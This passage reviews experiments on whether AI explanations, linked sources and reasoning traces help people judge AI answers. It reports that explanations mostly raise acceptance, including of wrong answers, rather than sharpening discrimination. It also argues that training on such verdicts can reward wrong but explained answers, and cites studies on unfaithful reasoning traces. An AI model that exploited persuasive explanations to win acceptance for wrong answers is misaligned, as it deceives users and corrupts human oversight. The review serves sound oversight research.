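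Participants were much more satisfied with explained answers. They rated how well each response justified its answer on a seven-point scale. Among responses without sources, wrong answers scored 2.8 without an explanation and 5.5 with one, the same score as explained right answers. Explanations also reduced how often participants wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer, from 65% to 28%, and made them more confident in their own answers. This fits the suspicion that an explanation makes people stop looking further, although participants could not pursue follow-up questions in the experiment.

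A smaller study by the same researchers let people question the model freely. Sixteen participants used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. Its first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of them, with an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7. They then repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up requests, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling the model it was wrong, and submitted the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot isolate their effect. But the errors occurred naturally, and follow-up requests seldom led participants to reject them.

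*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites Kim's experiment, Bansal and colleagues (2021) and Steyvers and colleagues (2025) as evidence that explanations make people more likely to agree with an AI's answer, whether or not it is correct. The direction of the effect therefore doesn't depend on one set of trick questions.

### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources had a more useful effect. When Theta gave no explanation, the links raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, a statistically reliable difference (p = 0.002). When Theta did explain its answer, the links still lowered agreement with wrong answers, from 82.8% to 76.9%, and hardly changed agreement with right ones.

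Kim and colleagues obtained the sources from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and found that they were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Some participants wrote that they trusted the linked pages more than Theta and changed their answer when the two disagreed. In the think-aloud study, one person accepted ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle about grains of rice on a Go board, then checked its sources and found that ChatGPT had the board size wrong.

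In the main experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and only 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were still right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Participants chose whether to open sources, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

Links can also reassure people who never open them. Some participants said that an answer was more credible simply because it had sources. The quotations in ChatGPT's fact-checking explanations had a similar appeal, even when they were wrong. Readers can check an answer against its source, but if they don't, the source may make a false claim easier to believe.

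Kim and colleagues also found self-contradictory explanations in 3 of the 12 responses defending a wrong answer. For example, Theta's answer to one question was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent (p = 0.002). The inconsistencies were accidental and occurred in only three questions, so those questions might have differed from the rest in other ways.

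*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed that doubt by deliberately varying consistency. In August 2025, 604 people received the same questions, again with responses from GPT-4o. Some of the right answers now contained contradictions too. For example, one response said divers could visit the sunken city of Port Royal, then said the authorities had banned diving there. People agreed with 85.2% of the consistent responses and 62.3% of the inconsistent ones.

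Those percentages combine right and wrong answers, so they measure how cautious people became, not how well they separated true from false. A contradiction shows that something in the text is wrong, but the error could be in the supporting detail rather than the answer. Every response in this experiment had an explanation, so the experiment also cannot confirm that adding one raises agreement.

Even participants who had first watched a short video presenting language models as machines agreed with inconsistent responses more often than not (57% of the time). The video made no clear difference to how often participants agreed with Theta overall.

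These contradictions were also easy to find, because the responses were a paragraph long and required no special knowledge. Kim and colleagues warn that the effect may shrink or vanish in longer or more technical texts. Looking for contradictions also doesn't help people detect a wrong explanation that is consistent throughout, like the one about Torre's ranking.

### Fact-checking with newer models

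We have found no study that directly repeats the 2023 fact-checking experiment with a stronger model. Kim's and Chen's studies with GPT-4o support that experiment's main finding, but they used trivia questions and wrong answers prepared in advance rather than a fact-checker's own mistakes.

Other recent experiments made different comparisons. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) tested explanations that GPT-4o wrote about COVID-19 and political misinformation, but did not show participants the model's verdict. The paper lists this as a limitation because real systems usually show both. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) had participants check answers that an AI system extracted from science news articles, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group checked them against the full article, another against three retrieved passages, and a third against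 a model's explanation. No group judged the answers unaided, so the experiment can compare explanations with source text but can't show how either affects accuracy relative to having no help.

The closest match is *Show me the evidence*, in which explanations did not measurably increase the use of wrong advice. Its 208 participants saw real fact-checking claims with verdicts from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized model, and could open two evidence documents on the same screen. They used wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict, and 32.1% with an explanation of the model's uncertainty. With about 70 people per group and four wrong verdicts per person, the study could easily have missed a 7-point increase like the one in Kim's experiment.

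Its participants also had a different choice, between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, so someone who was unsure could decline the verdict without calling it wrong. In a pilot, the researchers had asked people to judge claims true or false, but they often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI. Changing the question and adding a five-minute limit per claim drew participants' attention back to the AI.

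Easy access to evidence probably made the largest difference. In this study, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas 61% of Kim's participants never opened a source. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also reports that users often relied on the evidence to identify persuasive but misleading explanations. Explanations still replaced some checking, as 83% of participants without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one.

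## Does an explanation sharpen judgment or only raise acceptance?

Kim's experiment did not show whether explanations made people worse at judging Theta's answers or only more willing to agree with them. Overall accuracy can't settle this, because if an AI system is usually right, almost anything that makes people agree with it more often will make their verdicts more accurate.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that in much of the earlier evidence that explanations help, the AI would have done better alone. They listed eight studies in which an AI gave people advice and explained it, and by their reading this was true of all eight. In one of them, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time unaided and 75% of the time with help, but the AI was right 87% of the time. A participant who accepted every answer from the AI would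 have been right more often than the average participant who thought about the reviews.

### An AI no better than the people it advises

Bansal and colleagues therefore picked questions on which the AI and the participants were about equally accurate, so that participants would gain nothing by blindly agreeing with the AI. Some participants decided whether beer reviews were mostly positive or negative, others did the same with book reviews, and a third group answered logic questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI classified 84% of the reviews correctly and answered 65% of the LSAT questions correctly. In pilot studies, people scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on LSAT questions.

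The researchers recruited 1,626 crowdworkers, and each group had about 100 who passed a screening test. Each person judged 50 reviews or 20 LSAT questions, earned a bonus for accuracy and learned after every answer whether it was right.

One group worked without the AI, another saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and the remaining groups also saw explanations. For reviews, the explanations were highlighted words that had influenced the AI's answer. No automatic method gave reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so one of the researchers wrote arguments of up to two sentences, including arguments for wrong options. Some groups saw reasons only for the AI's answer, and some also saw reasons for its second choice. In an "adaptive" version, the reasons for the second choice appeared only when the AI's confidence was low.

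People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence score were more accurate than unaided people or the AI alone. On beer reviews they reached 89%, compared with 82% for unaided people and 84% for the AI. With an explanation of the AI's answer, people reached 88%. No form of explanation reliably improved accuracy over the confidence score on any of the three tasks.

Although these averages were flat, on beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. They report statistical tests for overall accuracy only, so the evidence for this split is somewhat weaker than the evidence for the null result.

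Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, explaining its answer raised people's accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence score. Most people could judge these reviews correctly without help, so the AI's mistakes were obvious, and participants may have learned to discount its advice. About 30% of participants said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on the LSAT. One stopped following its advice after getting two answers wrong. They could learn this way because they received feedback after each answer, which chatbot users seldom get.

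The researchers also read a sample of participants' comments on how they had worked. Of those who saw explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. Others used the highlights to skim the review.

### Explanations written by a language model

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, ran a similar comparison using fluent text by GPT-4o instead of highlighted words. They showed 320 people short profiles and asked whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw the model's prediction, which was right in roughly 70% of cases. Some also read a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive explanation.

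Accuracy did not differ measurably between the groups, but people followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation (p = 0.03). The extremely persuasive text had no such clear effect, perhaps because its exaggerations put readers off. Agreement rose at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones, though the researchers had not planned this analysis and label it exploratory.

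Explanations had little chance to do better on this task. A student's study hours and absences don't determine whether he passed, so a wrong prediction may have been the most reasonable guess. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which a person can learn to recognise, from random errors, which follow no pattern. Nobody can pick out random errors, however good the explanation. To test whether explanations sharpen judgment, an experiment needs wrong answers that a careful reader could in principle catch.

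### Measuring discrimination and readiness to accept

Signal detection theory provides a way to separate the two effects. It assumes that each answer gives the evaluator some amount of evidence that it is right, and that she accepts the answer if the evidence exceeds a threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average evidence for right answers and the average for wrong ones, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. If H is the correct acceptance rate and F the false acceptance rate, the standard formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, are:

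d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a rate into a position on the normal curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of zero. A negative c means she leans towards accepting answers, and a positive c means she leans towards rejecting them.

The evaluator who accepted 72 of 80 right answers and 12 of 20 wrong ones has an H of 0.90 and an F of 0.60, which give a d′ of 1.03 and a c of −0.77. A second evaluator with the same d′ but a c of zero would accept about 70% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. She would accept half as many wrong answers as the first evaluator, but she would also reject more right answers. Because most of the answers are right, only about 70% of her verdicts would be correct, compared with 80% for the first evaluator.

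*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes such a shift in people who used differently designed decision aids. Their overall accuracy was similar, but those who received recommendations needed less evidence before saying yes.

### The fact-checking results again

Si and colleagues report enough data to calculate both quantities for their five groups. In the table below, H is how often people agreed with ChatGPT's verdict when it was right, and F is how often they agreed when it was wrong. Three of the groups never saw the verdict, so their "agreement" only means that they reached the same conclusion.

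| What participants saw | H | F | d′ | c | H − F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim only** | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.10 |
| **Wikipedia passages** | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.91 | −0.35 | 0.33 |
| **Explanation** | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.74 | −0.76 | 0.22 |
| **Two-sided explanation** | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.76 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| **Passages and explanation** | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.95 | −0.65 | 0.30 |

Compared with no help, the one-sided explanation seems to have both sharpened readers' judgment and made them much more willing to agree. Their discrimination rose from 0.25 to 0.74, but the false acceptance rate also rose because the greater willingness to agree outweighed the better judgment.

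One-sided and two-sided explanations gave almost the same discrimination, 0.74 and 0.76, but people who saw two-sided explanations agreed with ChatGPT less readily. By this reading, the second text did not help them see which claims were false, and the missing overall verdict alone could explain their lower agreement.

These figures are rough because each group gave only about 70 verdicts on claims that ChatGPT got wrong. Based on the spreads Si and colleagues report, the difference in d′ between the one-sided and two-sided groups has a standard error of about 0.3, so the comparison could have missed a real difference of 0.5. The difference in c, 0.53, is much more reliable because it is at least three times its standard error.

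Calculating d′ from group averages also tends to understate it. If two evaluators both have a d′ of 1, but one is very lenient (c = −1) and the other very strict (c = 1), their average acceptance rates are 62% for right answers and 38% for wrong ones, which gives a d′ of only 0.62. A group whose members varied more in strictness than another's would therefore seem worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, even if it wasn't.

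The third difficulty is that ChatGPT's mistakes were probably on harder claims. People who saw only the Wikipedia passages, and not ChatGPT's verdict, also did worse on those claims. H and F come from different claims, so d′ partly reflects how hard each set was.

Kim's experiment largely avoids this problem because Theta gave some participants a right answer to a question and others a wrong answer to it. The same formulas give the following values.

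| What came with Theta's answer | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| **Explanation** | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| **Sources** | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| **Both** | 0.10 | −0.79 |

A negative d′ means that participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, as one would expect with questions that most people get wrong. Explanations lowered c by about a quarter of a unit, with or without sources, far more than chance would produce. They changed d′ by 0.17 in one case and −0.05 in the other, both well within chance. Links to sources improved discrimination, clearly so when there was no explanation, but hardly changed readiness to accept.

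For ordinary factual questions, the best available answer is that adding an explanation made people readier to accept an answer, without a detectable change in how well they told right answers from wrong ones. The fact-checking experiment did find a gain in discrimination, but only compared with no help at all, so it doesn't contradict this result.

### Measures that start from the person's own answer

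Acceptance rates have a weakness that Schemmer and colleagues point out. If someone agrees with a wrong answer, the AI may have persuaded her, or she may have believed it already. They therefore ask people to answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them change their minds. They leave out cases where the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

relative AI reliance = times the person switched to right advice ÷ times her first answer was wrong and the advice was right

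relative self-reliance = times the person kept her right answer ÷ times her first answer was right and the advice was wrong

A perfect judge would score 1 on both. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, which gives these definitions, also reports an experiment in which 199 people each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw the words that had most influenced it.

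Explanations raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could easily be chance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations did more than make people follow the AI more often, because if that were all, self-reliance would also have fallen significantly. But a significant change and a nonsignificant one may still be the same size, and judging by their test results, the difference between these two changes could also be chance.

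They also read the 71.9% rejection rate for wrong advice as a sign that people could recognise it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) suggests checking this by treating a switch to right advice as a hit and a switch to wrong advice as a false alarm. Without explanations, people switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, which gives a d′ of 0.04. They barely distinguished right advice from wrong and were reluctant to change their answers whatever the AI said. With explanations, the rates were 38.9% and 30.6%, for a d′ of about 0.23, so discrimination may have improved slightly.

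*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) used the same two ratios and found a clearer downside. People who saw explanations that included examples abandoned their own right answers more often than people who saw no explanation (lower relative self-reliance). They also followed good advice more often than people who saw explanations based only on features of the case (higher relative AI reliance).

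Asking people for their own answer first changes the task, as Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge. People may stick to an answer they have committed to, and someone who asks a chatbot a question often has not formed one. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes comparing people with an ideally rational decision-maker who faces the same task. This separates what people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely from what they lose by failing to tell when to follow it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, reports that little research has examined their validity or how far researchers agree about them.

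### How accurate the model must be for explanations to pay

An explanation that raises both acceptance rates helps when the model is right and hurts when it is wrong, so its overall effect depends on how often the model is right. Call that share p. Overall accuracy is then pH + (1 − p)(1 − F). If an explanation raises H by some amount, ΔH, and F by ΔF, it breaks even when the gain on right answers equals the loss on wrong ones:

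p × ΔH = (1 − p) × ΔF, so p = ΔF / (ΔH + ΔF)

In the fact-checking experiment, the explanation raised H by 0.26 and F by 0.14 compared with no help, so it breaks even at a model accuracy of 0.14 / 0.40, or 35%. Compared with the Wikipedia passages, it raised H by only 0.08 and F by 0.19, so it breaks even at about 70%. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, so the explanation looked slightly better than the passages. With a model that was right 60% of the time, it would have looked worse.

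The 70% is a loose estimate because it depends heavily on the 0.08, which is uncertain. If the true gain were 0.03, the break-even point would be 86%. Both estimates also rely on H and F staying the same as the model's accuracy changes, but a better model would probably make different mistakes and explain them differently.

The break-even points of 35% against no help and 70% against the passages are also based on weighting every mistake equally. If accepting a wrong answer is five times as bad as rejecting a right one, as it might be with a drug dose, they rise to about 73% and 92%.

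People can judge answers more accurately with explanations than with no help and still contribute little themselves. Someone who accepts every answer is exactly as accurate as the model. At the acceptance rates in this experiment, people who read explanations would be more accurate than that only if the model were right less than about 73% of the time. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, so they did worse than if they had accepted every answer.

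Model accuracy also affects the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which Palod and colleagues call false trust. It equals (1 − p)F / [pH + (1 − p)F]. For readers of the one-sided explanation, it would be 43% with a model that is right half the time, 17% at ChatGPT's accuracy and 4% with a model that is right 95% of the time, although they accept 65% of the wrong answers in each case. At ChatGPT's accuracy, the figure for people with no help is 19%, so the explanation slightly lowered the share of accepted answers that were wrong even though it made people accept more of the wrong answers. The share measures the risk of acting on an accepted answer, but it can't be compared between experiments that used different proportions of wrong answers.

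### What training on the verdicts would reward

When developers train a model on evaluators' verdicts, the difference H − F has a direct meaning. Suppose a model earns one point when an evaluator accepts its answer and nothing when she rejects it. A right answer then earns H points on average and a wrong one earns F. If the model answers correctly with probability q, its expected reward is:

qH + (1 − q)F = F + q(H − F)

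The reward a model gains by becoming more accurate is proportional to H − F. When H equals F, right and wrong answers receive the same reward, so training doesn't favor either. This is a simplification, since real systems usually learn from comparisons between answers and through a reward model, but the evaluators' weakness would carry over.

In the fact-checking table, the gap is 0.22 for one-sided explanations and 0.29 for two-sided ones, although d′ is nearly equal. When evaluators accept answers more readily, the gap can shrink even if they discriminate just as well, because someone who accepts nearly everything rewards wrong answers almost as often as right ones. Raising acceptance can therefore do harm, at least when the verdicts are used in training.

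Kim's results are worse. Without sources, unexplained right answers would get a reward of 0.67 and unexplained wrong ones 0.78, so training on these verdicts would favour wrong answers. A wrong answer with an explanation would get 0.83, more than a right answer with or without one. Kim and colleagues chose questions that mislead most people, and ordinary questions would not give such a perverse result. But training also includes questions that most raters get wrong, and on those the model would learn to give wrong answers with explanations.

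### What an experiment needs

An experiment on how explanations affect judgment needs a group that sees the AI's answer without an explanation. It also helps to show some people a right answer and others a wrong answer to the same question, though researchers usually have to prepare the wrong answers in advance.

The experiment also needs far more wrong answers than most have included. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false acceptance from 73% to 80%, about the size of the effect in Kim's study, it would need roughly 570 verdicts on wrong answers in each group. The fact-checking experiment had about 70. If each person sees only four wrong answers, many will accept all of them, and d′ can't be computed for those people because z(1) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common fix, which adds 0.5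 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of answers. This turns four out of four into 90%, but with so few answers the correction strongly affects the result.

Researchers have to report H and F separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. These gains look like better judgment only when cases with right and wrong advice are combined.

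## Does showing the model's reasoning help evaluators catch mistakes?

A reasoning trace gives an evaluator more to check than a short explanation does, perhaps including the line where the model went wrong. But a trace is long and often hard to follow, and it can look like careful work even when the answer is wrong. Palod and colleagues describe the effect of traces on users as largely unstudied, and their experiment tests it directly.

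### Exam problems that most readers could not solve

The problems came from JEE Advanced, a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, and covered mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problem themselves. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, and the wrong ones were errors it had made naturally. Each person judged eight answers and could earn 25 cents for each correct verdict.

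The researchers put about 25 people in each of five groups. One group saw only R1's answer. The other four each saw the answer with either the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace in under 250 words, a one-sided explanation or a two-sided one. The acceptance rates in the table are from the paper, and d′ (discrimination) and c (where a lower value means people accept more readily) are calculated from them.

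| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| **One-sided explanation** | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| **Two-sided explanation** | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| **Summary of the trace** | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| **Full trace** | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who read the model's full trace were as able to tell right answers from wrong ones as people who read explanations of both sides, and about 60% of the verdicts in each group were correct. The researchers conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but these figures don't support their claim that only two-sided explanations improve this ability.

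The paper's table shows that the two-sided, summary and trace groups all accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the answer-only group, though the trace group rejected only a fraction of a percentage point more wrong answers. The paper also incorrectly states that only the two-sided group did both. Contrary to the paper's claim, traces and one-sided explanations did not increase false trust. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was highest in the answer-only group, at 47.3%, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other four.

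Compared with the trace, the two-sided explanation led people to reject about seven more of every 100 wrong answers, but also about seven more of every 100 right ones. That trade-off is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

All these differences are uncertain because each acceptance rate is based on about 100 verdicts. The standard error of the difference between two values of d′ is about 0.26, so even the largest gap, between the answer alone and the full trace, could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.11). The researchers compared each of the other groups with the two-sided group on three measures of people's verdicts, and two of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant. Compared with the two-sided group, people who saw a one-sided explanation had 1.73 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer (p = 0.017), and people who saw only the answer were correct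 less often overall (p = 0.032).

Both results could be due to chance. For the first, evaluators accepted 58 of 100 wrong answers in one condition and 45 of 96 in the other, and a simple comparison of those counts gives a p-value of about 0.12. The paper's own intervals for the size of both differences include zero. The paper also does not compare the full trace with the answer alone, which would show whether traces help.

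Most users of the best-known systems see something closest to the summaries in the experiment. The experiment gives little evidence that these summaries help or hurt evaluators, since people who read them accepted 58.5% of all answers and people who saw only the answer accepted 57.3%.

### When readers know the solution and when they do not

Before seeing each of R1's answers, participants said whether they knew the solution at once, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table shows how often their verdicts were correct.

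| What participants saw | Knew the solution | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| **One-sided explanation** | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| **Two-sided explanation** | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |
| **Summary of the trace** | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| **Full trace** | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |

The first column is weak evidence that long texts confuse people who already know the solution, because each figure comes from only 11 to 35 verdicts. These counts are calculated from the published percentages. The 61.5% for two-sided explanations, for example, is 8 out of 13.

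The other two columns are more informative. Palod and colleagues emphasize that two-sided explanations helped most when people were unsure whether they could solve a problem. That holds for people who thought they might solve it, but those who could not did slightly better with the full trace.

Combining these two columns gives the study's best sign that traces can help. On problems that participants did not claim to know, about 47% of verdicts were correct with the answer alone and 60% with either the full trace or the two-sided explanation. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap this large (p ≈ 0.01). The gap is partly hidden in the overall results because people in the answer-only group happened to claim more often that they knew the solution. However, this analysis was unplanned, and it treats each person's eight verdicts as if they came from eight different people.

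### A trace that seems helpful

After each verdict, participants who had seen a text said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the full traces. Although a different model had written the one-sided explanations, participants more often said these helped them understand R1 than said so of R1's own text.

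*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) also asked people to rate the reasoning that accompanied a model's answers to questions about short lists of facts. According to Palod and colleagues' summary of the study, users found traces the hardest kind of reasoning to interpret.

People accepted 86.7% of the answers whose reasoning traces they found helpful and 35.6% of the others. Readers can calculate from the published percentages how these results divided between right and wrong answers.

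| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace seemed helpful** | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| **Trace did not seem helpful** | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

Readers found the trace helpful for 62 of the 100 right answers and 51 of the 100 wrong ones. If half of all answers are right, an answer whose trace seems helpful has only a 55% chance of being right. Yet when a wrong answer came with a trace that seemed helpful, people accepted it more than 80% of the time.

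People rated the trace after giving their verdict, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer. The ratings therefore can't show that a clear trace caused anyone to accept a wrong answer.

### Which errors readers notice

In one of the study's sample problems, R1 had to evaluate an integral. Its trace shows the calculation line by line, but the summary replaces those lines with "After performing the necessary calculations" and the result. R1 was right, but if it had made a mistake in those lines, readers of the summary could not have found it.

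Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how well people notice missing steps and other faults in a model's reasoning. They showed 800 crowdworkers one item each: a picture, a short description of a social situation, the model's step-by-step reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Half of the verdicts matched the label in MORALISE, the dataset the situations came from, and half contradicted it.

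The researchers planted errors in reasoning that GPT-4V had written and two people had checked for faults. They chose a sentence that mattered to the verdict. To create an omission, they deleted the sentence and edited the remaining text to hide the gap. For a contradiction, they reversed the sentence's main claim so that it clashed with the rest. For a hallucination, they added a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. Annotators reviewed a sample of 120 altered texts and found the intended error in 95.8% of them.

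Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how willing they would be to trust the system to make similar judgments.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No planted error** | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| **Omission** | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| **Contradiction** | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
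| **Hallucination** | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People caught about two thirds of the contradictions and hallucinations but missed most omissions, even though they were told to look for errors. Readers can see a contradiction or an invented object in the text, and in this experiment they could also compare the text with the picture, but to notice an omission they have to work out what the argument needs and doesn't include. Omissions were also the hardest errors to catch for the six AI models that Park and colleagues tested on the same texts.

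Omissions were also the most common fault GPT-5.2 found in reasoning that these six models wrote without planted errors. But leaving out a step is not always a mistake. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought the missing step was too obvious to mention, and in some cases they may have been right.

The researchers also varied the tone, adding words such as "might" and "perhaps" to some texts and "definitely" and "without doubt" to others. People reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged texts, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Agreement and trust hardly changed.

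Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But these percentages seem to include texts without a planted error, since people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed texts alone. A confident tone may have made people less willing to report an error in any text, without making them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound.

### Trust follows the verdict

Participants who agreed with the verdict tended to trust the system (the two ratings had a correlation of 0.82). The verdict also affected trust more than the quality of the reasoning did. When the verdict matched the benchmark and the reasoning had no planted error, average trust was 4.45. A hallucination in the reasoning lowered it to 3.02, but a verdict that contradicted the benchmark lowered it to 1.97 even without a planted error.

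People were also more likely to report an error when they disagreed with the verdict. When the reasoning had no planted error, 4% reported one if the verdict matched the benchmark and 27% if it did not. With a planted contradiction, the figures were 55% and 82%. The increases were similar, at 23 and 27 points, so disagreeing with the verdict apparently did not help people tell contradictory reasoning from reasoning without a planted error.

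However, the 27% were not necessarily wrong. If an argument leads to a moral verdict that most people reject, a reader can reasonably suspect that one of its steps is faulty, even if the researchers found no omission, contradiction or hallucination in it. Moral questions also lack answers that everyone accepts, so these results may not apply to mathematics or factual questions.

Park and colleagues also found that people who missed a planted error trusted the system about as much (3.12) as people who read reasoning with no planted error (3.23). People who reported the error gave an average trust rating of 1.99. This fits the idea that noticing errors reduces trust, but people who already disliked the verdict may have been more likely both to look for errors and to give low ratings.

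### Why a sound-looking trace is weak evidence

A model can use the reasoning it has already written to work out what comes next, but much of its computation never appears in the text. Readers who treat the written reasoning as a record of how the model reached its answer may therefore misunderstand what the model did.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences of a trace influenced later ones. They took traces that DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 had written for 15 school mathematics problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as having influenced it.

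The researchers then gave 80 university graduates 50 questions, each asking which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one. The participants were right 29% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Spending longer on a question did not help. They did better on R1's traces (37.8%) than on Qwen3's (20.9%).

In one problem, James runs several 60-metre sprints a week, and the model's reasoning trace includes the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" from earlier in the trace affected that sentence. Deleting an earlier sentence that gave the distance did not, although a reader would naturally guess that the later sentence depended on it.

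The test has two limits. In the example, the problem itself gives the distance, so the model could still find it there after the researchers deleted it from the trace. The test also measured what the model wrote next, not whether its final answer would have changed. It shows that readers misjudge how the parts of a trace depend on one another, but it doesn't show that the model reached its answers in some way unrelated to the trace.

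Palod and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* and *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, as showing that models do not always follow their own reasoning traces. They also cite recent work that found only a loose relationship between whether a trace is correct and whether the answer is. A trace that looks sound is evidence for an answer only to the extent that such traces accompany right answers more often than wrong ones. If the relationship is loose, a sound-looking trace should raise an evaluator's confidence in the answer only a little.

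None of this matters much if the reader can check every step, as with Claude's account of adding 36 and 59. But most participants who read R1's traces could not check the physics or the calculus, so they had to judge the reasoning by how it looked.

Readers catch more mistakes when they can follow the steps. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people checked step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems and tried to point out the wrong step. They detected 73.5% of the errors with ordinary text and 85.6% with an interactive diagram of the same reasoning. They also took about seven seconds less per problem with the diagram.

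These rates probably overstate how well people check answers in everyday use. The researchers drew on a pool of 450 flawed solutions and only 50 sound ones, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. No group saw only the final answers, so the experiment can compare ways of presenting the reasoning but can't measure the effect of showing it.

In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about evaluating trust, with and without a model's step-by-step explanations. The explanations improved their accuracy by 29%, but this overall gain doesn't show whether people also accepted more wrong answers.

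Making a trace easier to read can also increase acceptance. *HoT* (2025) tested reasoning with highlights that linked the steps to facts in the question. With highlights, people checked answers in nearly 25% less time and were more accurate when the model was right, but the highlights also tended to make them believe that an answer was correct.

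## When does an explanation help people reject a wrong answer?

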